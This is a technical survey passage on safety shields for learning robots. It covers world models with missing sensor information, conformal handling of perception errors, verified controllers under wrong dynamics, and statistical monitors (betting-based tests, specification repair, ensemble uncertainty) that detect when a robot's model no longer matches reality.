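A latent shield can fail because its sensors do not measure what safety depends on. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* with a physical robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The arm's ordinary policy left the pan on the hotplate, so the shield had to lift it before the wax reached 72°C.

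The researchers trained one world model on colour images and another on colour and thermal images, using 180 recordings in which a person controlled the arm. They computed a latent safety filter from each model. The arm lifted the pan in all 20 trials with the colour-and-thermal filter, but failed to lift it in 17 with the colour-only filter.

The colour-only shield intervened at a lower average temperature than the thermal shield, though the temperatures varied much more. Its backup policy then usually left the pan on the hotplate, which the model's prediction errors may explain. When the researchers simulated 16 steps ahead on held-out recordings, the colour-only model wrongly classified 14.9% of outcomes as overheating, compared with 0.4% for the thermal model. In one recording, the colour-only model predicted that lifting the pan would end in overheating, and a backup policy trained on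 such predictions would learn that lifting has little benefit.

To measure the missing information before deployment, Kim and colleagues estimated how much an image X reduces the uncertainty about the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, which measures how uncertain the label is without the image. I(Y; X) is the mutual information, the part of that uncertainty that the image removes. The ratio I(Y; X)/H(Y) is 0 if the image provides no information about safety and 1 if it determines the label. The estimated ratio was 0.22 for colour images and 0.80 for thermal ones.

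Ordinary accuracy was a poor indicator of how well a simple classifier separated safe from unsafe images. The classifier labelled 87% of the colour images correctly, but its accuracy averaged equally over safe and unsafe images was only 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. The test set was small (a tenth of 40 recordings), but the difference between the two cameras was large.

One fix is to give the robot a thermal camera. Kim and colleagues also found one that needs the camera only during training. They gave the world model colour images as input but trained it to reconstruct the thermal images as well. The resulting shield lifted the pan in all 20 trials using only the colour camera. It still could not measure the temperature, and it intervened earlier and at less consistent times than the shield with the thermal camera.

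In their second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and a spill of more than five grains counted as a violation. The camera could show a violation once it happened, but it gave too little warning because it could not show whether the bottle was full. In 50 unshielded trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model estimated the chance of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once.

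The researchers fixed this by calibrating the threshold instead of the model. They used the predictions for the 50 recorded spills to choose a threshold that should let through about 12% of movements that cause spills. The colour-only shield then had to reject any movement with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, while the threshold for the shield with the touch sensor was 24%.

| Shield | Full bottle, spilled | Empty bottle, allowed to pour |
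|---|---|---|
| Colour camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Colour camera and touch sensor | 14% | 60% |

Calibration made the two shields equally safe, but the colour-only shield rejected most harmless movements because it could not distinguish them from dangerous ones. The 12% target holds only for spills like the recorded ones, so a different pouring policy would need new calibration data.

In the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, the camera showed the block, but the encoder discarded it. The accident count alone would not have revealed this fault. Without a shield, the ball touched the block at the end of 11% of episodes. With the shield whose latent state omitted the block, this fell to 3%, probably because the shield rejected so many actions that it kept the ball from reaching its goal in 61% of the episodes where the goal was reachable.

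### Correct models with a wrong state

A shield with a perfect model still permits a dangerous move if it receives the wrong state from perception. For instance, the vision system may classify an icy tile as dry, and more data about slipping would not correct that error.

Scarbro and colleagues studied this problem with a simulated wheeled robot that stood in for an aeroplane on a taxiway. A neural network estimated the robot's distance and angle from the centre line from camera images. The researchers divided the distance into five ranges and the angle into three, giving 15 states. At each step the controller could go straight, left or right, and the robot failed if it left the taxiway or turned too far.

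Their remedy, conformal shielding, replaces the network's single best guess with a set of possible states. The designer calibrates these sets like the thresholds in the maze experiment, but on images with known states. Each image's score is one minus the probability the network gave the true state. With 825 calibration images and a target of 95%, the threshold is the 785th-lowest score. For a new image, the set contains every state that would score at or below this threshold. The shield then permits only actions that are safe enough in every state in the set, so it would block the fast move for an image that could show either ice or a dry tile.

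In the tests, the shield looked five steps ahead, with risk limits of 10%, 20% or 30%. The researchers measured how often the network produced each set of states, put these frequencies into an MDP and computed the probability of failure over up to 30 steps. Failure was generally less likely with conformal shielding than with a shield that used the network's best guess. The researchers did not compare either shield with an unshielded robot.

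The safer shields often left the robot stuck. If the set contains a state near the left edge and another near the right, the first may require a right turn and the second a left turn, so no action is safe in both. At the 95% target, the robot rarely got stuck and completed more runs than with the ordinary shield. At 99% and 99.5%, the sets were larger, and the robot got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs than with the ordinary shield. A robot on the ground can stop and take another picture, but an aircraft in flight would need a different fallback.

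The 95% guarantee depends on new images coming from the same distribution as the calibration images. Scarbro and colleagues collected the calibration images by placing the robot at random on the taxiway, but a shielded robot spends its time in different places. They state that they have not yet established the safety guarantee they want for each action, and suggest collecting new calibration data with the shield running and repeating the procedure.

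The guarantee is also an average over all images. If icy tiles make up 4% of the calibration images and the network always mistakes them for dry ones, the sets can miss every icy tile and still meet the 95% target. Even if coverage were 95% for every kind of image, the chance of at least one miss in 30 independent images would be 79%. Not every miss causes an accident, but the 95% target for a single image does not measure the safety of a whole run.

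But perception errors in successive images are seldom independent. A shadow or a dirty lens could cause the same mistake many times in a row. The MDP draws a new set at each step based only on the robot's true state, so the computed failure probabilities may be too low.

### A verified controller for the wrong car

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, tested a shield with a computer-checked safety proof under dynamics that its model did not include. Their simulated car had to follow another without hitting it or falling too far behind. As long as the observed motion agreed with the model, the shield restricted the agent to actions verified as safe. After a disagreement, it permitted every action, because the proof no longer applied.

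The researchers tested the learned policies from 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable. With a correct model, the shielded policies never crashed, while ordinary reinforcement learning led to a crash from more than 10,400 of these states. The researchers then added a disturbance that moved the cars two units closer together with a probability of 5% at each step. With this disturbance, three to seven starting states led to a crash under the shielded policies, depending on the length of training, compared with about 10,500 to 10,950 under the unshielded ones. Raising the probability to 50% increased the number for shielded policies to 41, or 0.3% of the starting states.

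These results would look worse for a more useful controller. The shielded car fell too far behind from at least 96% of the starting states, and a large gap leaves room to absorb unexpected disturbances. The unshielded agent was also a weak comparison, since it crashed from about 82% of the starting states even without disturbances.

The researchers reduced crashes slightly by rewarding the agent for returning to conditions that the model describes. At the 50% disturbance level, the number of starting states that led to a crash fell from 41 to 34.

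The same shield did much worse when the error affected every use of the accelerator and brakes. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) reports a later test in which an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration relative to the lead car. The factor was constant within each episode but could change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, there were 204 crashes with the older shield and none with a new one. The two tests are not directly comparable, because the earlier one counted crashes by finished policies and this one counted crashes during training.

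A wrong braking factor is dangerous because the shield relies on braking to keep the robot safe. Suppose the robot's brakes decelerate it at 2 metres per second squared in the model but only 1 in reality. At 1 metre per second, the robot needs 50 centimetres to stop instead of 25. The shield lets it approach the pit until another step would leave barely 25 centimetres. When the shield then brakes, the robot is already too close to stop in time.

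The new shield starts with several candidate models, each with its own proof. It permits an action only if it is safe under every remaining candidate, and removes a candidate as soon as an observation contradicts it. With candidate decelerations of 1 and 2, the robot must at first leave 50 centimetres to stop. If it brakes for a tenth of a second at a safe distance, its speed falls to 0.9 metres per second under the first candidate and 0.8 under the second. If the measured speed is 0.8, the shield removes the first candidate and lets the robot go closer to the edge.

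One version of the algorithm chooses safe actions to distinguish the candidate models, so the shield becomes less restrictive sooner. The designer can also generate new candidates with a library of model changes. Each change adjusts the equations, the controller and the proof together. One change adds a disturbance to the motion, and another turns a stationary obstacle into a moving one.

Fulton and Platzer prove that this shield prevents all violations if the true model is among the candidates. If it is not, the observations may eventually rule out every candidate. The published algorithm permits any action that is safe under all remaining candidates, so it permits every action when none remain. For example, if the real deceleration is 0.5, the first measurement rules out both candidates and leaves the robot unprotected. A designer should add a rule for this case, such as braking at once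 and calling an operator. A single faulty reading could also rule out the correct model, unless that model allows for sensor noise.

### Latent shields on altered dynamics

Learned world models can fail in the same way when the system changes after training. In a simulated test from *When World Models Lie*, a car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The world model had learned from 1,500 recordings without such a zone, so it underestimated how far the car would travel in each step. In the published example run, the latent safety filter of Nakamura and colleagues intervened too late, and the car hit an obstacle. Two later versions of the filter, designed to cope with model errors, also failed to prevent the collision.

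The world model's ordinary errors alone can cause an accident. In a second simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. In one run without added disturbance, the original filter intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover. The researchers also changed the world model's time step and delayed its camera images by up to four steps.

They then tested all four shields on a physical arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The arm replayed recorded movements, half of which had ended with the tomato outside the bin. Each shield had to interrupt these failures without disturbing the successful throws. Each of the three conditions had 20 failed and 20 successful recordings, for a total of 480 runs across the shields.

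When the movements resembled the training data, all four shields prevented many of the failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, the original filter and one of the later versions prevented few failures. The other later version still prevented many because it classified the jerk as unfamiliar and therefore unsafe. All three performed much worse when the camera images were ten steps (about two-thirds of a second) old. The arm moved normally in that test, but the shields were evaluating a situation that had already passed.

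The fourth shield, the researchers' proposed repair, compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next observation. As the difference grows, it evaluates safety for worse states near the prediction. It prevented many failures in all three conditions, and with delayed images it prevented twice as many as the best of the other shields. But in the simulated vase task with added disturbances, it left more attempts unfinished because the ordinary policy had not learned to continue after an intervention.

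The comparison is fair because every shield was tested on the same replayed movements, but the replays do not show how a policy would react to being interrupted. The shields for the wax, the rice and the tomato were trained on recordings of physical robots, so these experiments do not test whether a shield trained in a simulator would remain safe on a physical robot.

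## Detecting during operation that the model is wrong

When the environment stops matching the model, the shield keeps looking up risks that no longer apply. Detecting the mismatch requires a monitor, a separate program that compares the model with what happens and raises an alarm when they differ.

The clearest sign that the model is wrong is a transition to which it assigns probability zero, for instance when the robot moves forward and ends up two tiles back. If the sensors are right, one such observation is proof. If the model allows every outcome, the monitor has to count outcomes and check whether their frequencies fit the estimated probability intervals. With a neural world model, the monitor can measure how far each prediction is from the next observation, or how much the current input differs from the training data. Checking the input can reveal a possible error before the robot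 acts, but the evidence is indirect because a model can be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones.

### Testing the intervals rather than the estimate

The robot's log of 10 slips in 1,000 fast moves gave a point estimate of 1% and a Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.25% to 2.6%. Suppose the robot then slips five times in 100 fast moves during operation. If the slip probability is 1%, five or more slips have a probability of 0.34%, so a monitor that tests the point estimate would probably raise an alarm. If the slip probability is 2.6%, five or more slips have a probability of 12%. The robust shield allows for that slip probability, so these slips are no reason to doubt its guarantee.

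Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, argue that monitoring a single learned model is uninformative because such a model is almost certainly slightly wrong. If the real slip probability is 2% and the model's estimate is 1%, a good monitor of that estimate raises an alarm after about 770 fast moves, even though the robust shield is valid throughout. Kurečka and colleagues therefore test whether the true probabilities lie outside the intervals.

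### Testing after every move

Suppose the monitor counts slips in blocks of 100 fast moves and raises an alarm at six or more. With a slip probability of 2.6%, this happens in 4.7% of blocks, so the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 blocks is 62%. A test designed to be run once loses its guarantee when the monitor runs it repeatedly, as do intervals that a program keeps recomputing.

Kurečka and colleagues solve this with the imaginary gambler used to construct confidence sequences, who here stakes all the money on every move. The bets must be fair for every probability in the interval. If the monitor raises an alarm when the money has grown from 1 unit to 20, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5% over the whole run. For interval models, they prove that any monitor with such a bound on false alarms can be replaced by a betting monitor that raises the alarm no later.

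A gambler who suspects a slip probability of 8% can use these factors:

after a slip: 0.08 / 0.0261 = 3.07

after a successful move: 0.92 / 0.9739 = 0.945

At a slip probability of 2.61% the average factor is 1, and at lower probabilities it is below 1. After the 5 slips in 100 moves, the gambler has 1.2 units, so there is no alarm. The same gambler betting against the point estimate would have 31 units, which would trigger an alarm.

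If the slip probability is 8%, the money reaches 20 units after about 80 fast moves, with six or seven slips. Smaller changes take much longer to detect. At 4%, even the best bet takes about 900 moves, with about 37 slips. A single fast move would still meet the 5% limit at that probability, so an alarm shows that the guarantee no longer applies but doesn't show that the robot is exceeding its permitted risk.

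These figures are for a model that is wrong from the start. If the robot first makes 1,000 moves at a slip probability of 1%, the gambler loses almost everything. If the floor then changes and the probability jumps to 8%, winning the money back takes about 1,300 moves and over 100 slips. One remedy is to start a new gambler every 100 moves and raise the alarm threshold for the i-th one to 20 · i(i + 1) units, which keeps the total false-alarm probability at 5%. The eleventh gambler, who starts just as the floor changes, needs about 210 moves and 17 slips to reach its threshold.

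### Pooling evidence across states

A monitor that bets separately on every transition learns slowly, because the agent may visit each state only a few times. Kurečka and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on a line of 13 cells. In the model, a move succeeds with probability between 65% and 85% and otherwise takes the agent the opposite way. In the real environment, wind adds 20 percentage points to the probability of moving right.

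When the agent chose left 90% of the time, a monitor that learned each transition separately needed about 2,100 steps to raise an alarm. A monitor that used the cells' coordinates needed about 350, because it could combine data from all cells to learn that the agent drifts right. A monitor given the true probabilities would have needed about 130.

A monitor can miss a model's errors if it pools predictions across cases where the errors cancel out. In *Alignment Monitoring*, Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025) score how well a model predicts each next state and compute an interval for the true score as the system runs. Kurečka and colleagues built betting monitors from such scores and found that they miss the model's error on the windy line if the agent moves left and right equally often. The wind makes unlikely outcomes more common in one direction and less common in the other, so overall,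 outcomes with a predicted probability of 25% still occur 25% of the time.

Their own monitor averages the money of 300 gamblers with different betting rules. They tested it on 925 combinations of environment, modelling error and interval width. False alarms stayed below 5% wherever the model was right. Among the runs where a gambler who knew the true probabilities raised an alarm, their monitor missed 5.0%, compared with 15.8% for the score-based monitor and 21.5% for the one that learned each transition separately.

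### Betting against a simulator

The betting factors above require known probabilities or intervals. A simulator or neural world model often provides only samples. Bortolato (2026), in *Betting against the simulator*, handles this case by running the simulator M times from the current state, under the action actually taken. A scoring function, such as a classifier trained to tell real outcomes from simulated ones, then rates all M + 1 outcomes. The gambler's money changes by the factor

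(M + 1) · (score of the real outcome) / (sum of all M + 1 scores)

If the simulator is right, the real outcome is one more draw from the same distribution, so this factor averages exactly 1 for any scoring function. With 19 simulations that each score 1 and a real outcome that scores 5, the factor is 20 · 5/24, or about 4.2. For small errors in the simulator, 19 simulations give 95% of the detection speed of unlimited simulations.

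The simulations must use the same action and starting state as the real system. If the program compared the robot's fast moves with simulations of randomly chosen moves, slips would look about twice as common in reality as in the simulator, even if the simulator were perfect. In Bortolato's application to a trial of insulin doses, a monitor that restarted the simulator from each participant's current state raised false alarms in 2% of trials. When the simulations left out the participants' history, there were false alarms in 95% of trials.

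Bortolato also points out that such a monitor collects no data about actions that are never taken. These include the actions the shield blocks, where an undetected model error mostly reduces reward. They also include emergency manoeuvres such as hard braking, which the shield relies on for safety but the robot rarely performs, so the monitor may have no evidence that the brakes still work.

### Repairing a logical specification

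If the model consists of logical rules, the designer can write down each assumption about the environment and have a program check it at every step. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, also repair the rules automatically. GR(1) is a subset of linear temporal logic in which a specification has the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the system meets these guarantees".

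One example is a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water gets high, and it must stay off after methane appears because pumping could then cause an explosion. The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both rules, and the original shield's behaviour is undefined.

When the checker detects such a violation, it pauses the agent. The repair program then weakens the assumptions until they allow what happened. It does this with inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules consistent with given examples. Another program then checks whether the system can still meet its guarantees. If not, it constructs a strategy the environment could use to break them, and the repair program weakens a guarantee to rule out this failure. In the mine, the repair program drops the assumption and requires pumping only when there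 is no methane. Finally, it computes a new shield.

Agents with a fixed shield for both rules obeyed them in all training runs, but complied in none of the tests in which high water and methane could coincide. Compliance in these tests means obeying the repaired rules, since obeying the original ones was impossible. With the repair, agents complied in every run, and their average reward was almost as high as with the fixed shield (−765 compared with −747). A fixed controller computed from the repaired rules also complied but earned only −1,018.

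In the submarine game Seaquest, the designer assumed that oxygen falls by one unit per step. In the tests, it fell twice as fast once it reached 48 units. The original shield almost always let the submarine run out of oxygen, while the repaired one never did. The repair worked by dropping the requirement to reach divers at two of the depths.

The repair came just in time, because the submarine rises 4 units of depth per step, so surfacing from the maximum depth of 92 takes 23 steps and uses 46 units of oxygen at the faster rate. If the change had come with 40 units left, a submarine at the bottom could not have been saved, although the original shield would have allowed it to be there. The soundness theorem doesn't exclude this outcome. It shows only that the system can meet the repaired guarantees, and the repair may weaken a safety guarantee too. The specification already contained a variable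 for the faster oxygen loss, so the program did not have to identify what had changed.

This method cannot check some assumptions. To guarantee that high water eventually recedes, Georgescu and colleagues assume that the methane always clears eventually. No finite run can disprove this, so the checker can only issue a warning when the methane has not cleared for a long time. Logical repair also handles changes in what is possible better than changes in how often something happens. For example, a rise in the robot's slip probability from 1% to 8% violates no rule.

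### Treating unfamiliar situations as failures

Camera images and latent states rarely repeat exactly, so counting outcomes is of little use for a neural world model. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) instead estimate where the model lacks data. Their method, UNISafe, extends the latent safety filter by Nakamura and colleagues. It trains five or ten small networks, each with different random starting weights, to predict the next latent state as a normal distribution. The networks' predictions tend to agree where training data are plentiful and often differ elsewhere.

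UNISafe measures the disagreement as

u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each predicted distribution)

Here H is a form of entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Subtracting the average entropy removes ordinary randomness, which all the networks agree on. For two equally wide predictions of a single number, u is 0 if their centres coincide and 0.38 if the centres are two standard deviations apart, and it never exceeds 0.69.

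Conformal calibration sets the threshold for u. For each recording kept out of training, the program finds the value that u stays below in 95% of the steps. With 100 such recordings, the threshold is the 96th-lowest of these values. In a new recording from the same source, u stays below the threshold in at least 95% of the steps, with 95% confidence. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but does not guarantee that the program will detect unfamiliar ones.

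UNISafe then treats every transition above the threshold as a failure, just as it treats a collision. Because the filter learns to avoid states from which failure is inevitable, it also steers away from unfamiliar situations before reaching them. The table shows the results of 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block from a stack without the top one falling.

| Shield | Safe successes | Failures | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
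|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Original latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, counting ordinary randomness as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe prevented a third of the failures that the original filter let through, but it replaced five times as many actions. Counting ordinary randomness as uncertainty prevented slightly more failures but left over a quarter of the attempts unfinished. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded failures on a real robot arm playing Jenga, and the tower collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the original filter.

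The networks' predictions can agree and still be wrong, since all the networks learn from the same data. In the slippery-car test from *When World Models Lie*, the disagreement barely changed when the car entered the slippery zone, and it stayed below the threshold until the collision. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found a related problem when Dreamer-type world models predict many steps ahead. The predictions drift towards latent states that are common in the training data, where disagreement shrinks even as the error grows.

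### Adjusting caution to observed errors

The filter in *When World Models Lie* instead uses the observed error, the distance between predicted and observed latent states. Before each action, it draws a ball around the new prediction, with a radius based on past errors, and searches the ball for the state with the lowest safety value. If this value is too low, the backup policy takes over.

The radius follows a rule called adaptive conformal inference. The designer sets a target α for the share of steps in which the error may exceed the radius. The radius is the (1 − α_t) quantile of past errors, and α_t changes after every step:

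α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − miss)

Here, miss is 1 if the error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. The experiments used α = 20% and λ = 0.05. With these values, a miss moves the radius from the 80th percentile of past errors to the 84th, while a hit moves it to the 79th. A cap, calibrated on separate recordings, keeps the filter from considering states that make no physical sense.

In the slippery zone, the error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away in time. On the physical robot arm, delayed images increased the error but not the disagreement between networks, which probably explains why this filter did better than UNISafe in that test. In the simulated vase task with altered timing, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but largely because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar and stalled. The search took about 40 milliseconds per step, while the other filters took 17 or 18,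 but it was fast enough for an arm that acts 15 times per second.

The paper proves a bound on how often the error exceeds the radius, but the bound is loose. For a 100-step run with the vase task's settings, it guarantees with 95% confidence only that the error exceeds the radius in at most 47% of steps. The theorem assumes that the run resembles the calibration recordings, which may not be true once the filter intervenes, and it does not bound the number of accidents. The filter also misses errors in quantities that the encoder ignores. If the latent state leaves out the temperature of the wax or the position of the block, the predicted and inferred states can agree perfectly while the danger grows.

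### Responding to an alarm

Stopping is the simplest response where standing still is safe. In UNISafe, the robot halts and asks for human help if even the backup action would lead to a transition with too much disagreement. In the Jenga task, the robot carried on when the researchers changed the colour of the target block, but halted when the camera image differed greatly from the training data.

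A moving car or aircraft cannot simply halt, so it needs a backup controller or a human who can take over. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) suggests handing control to the driver or applying the emergency brakes when its monitor predicts an accident. The monitor looks for patterns in the agent's reward estimates that preceded accidents in earlier tests. It gave warnings about halfway through a run, which leaves time for a handover. A backup controller is useful only if the cause of the alarm has not also disabled it. For example, worn wheels that make a robot slip more often will probably also make its brakes less effective.

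Widening the intervals lets the robot continue more cautiously, but the old data can outweigh the new, as with linearly updating intervals. If 8 of the next 100 fast moves end in a slip, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the slip probability is about 3.4% for the combined log but about 22% for the new moves alone, so the shield blocks the fast move only if the old data is left out. After an alarm, the designer should therefore discard data from before the change, even though this makes the shield much stricter for a while.

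The robot then has to relearn the model, but the stricter shield blocks the moves it needs to try. *DARLING* (2026), a reinforcement learning method for changing environments, restarts learning whenever it detects a change and forces the agent to probe at regular intervals to avoid missing changes. Its analysis counts false alarms and late detections as failures, because a false alarm discards good data and a late detection leaves the agent with a wrong model. For a shielded robot, forced probing carries the same risks as other exploration outside the shield.

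False alarms also become more of a problem as the number of robots grows. If 1,000 robots each have a monitor with a 5% false-alarm probability, up to 50 of them may stop for no reason. To keep the probability of any false alarm in the fleet at 5%, each robot's monitor would need a threshold of 20,000 units, and detecting a slip probability of 8% would then take about 270 moves and 21 slips per robot. A single monitor that bets on the moves of all the robots needs only about 80 moves and six or seven slips across the fleet. But if only one robot has worn wheels, the others' successful moves hide its slips, so the designer may want both kinds of monitor.

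### When the first evidence is the accident

In the pit example, the monitor can detect a higher slip probability only from falls, so if one fall destroys the robot, the alarm comes too late to save it. The monitors described here also cannot guarantee a warning before the robot reaches a hazard that was missing from the training data. Predictions may match observations until then, and the networks in an ensemble may all predict that the next step is safe.

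The designer can improve the odds by monitoring a problem that precedes accidents. Suppose the robot's wheels briefly slip on 10% of fast moves, and one in ten slips ends in a fall. In a log of 1,000 moves, the upper limit for the slip probability is about 14%. If a more slippery floor raises the slip probability to 80%, the fall probability rises to 8%, as before. But a gambler betting on slips reaches 20 units after about three moves, when the chance that the robot has already fallen is only about 22%.

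The same approach works for emergency manoeuvres. A robot that brakes hard once a day on open floor can compare its stopping distance with the model's prediction before it has to stop beside the pit. The shield also needs enough margin to keep the system safe until an alarm is raised. The submarine had enough with 48 units of oxygen but would not have with 40.
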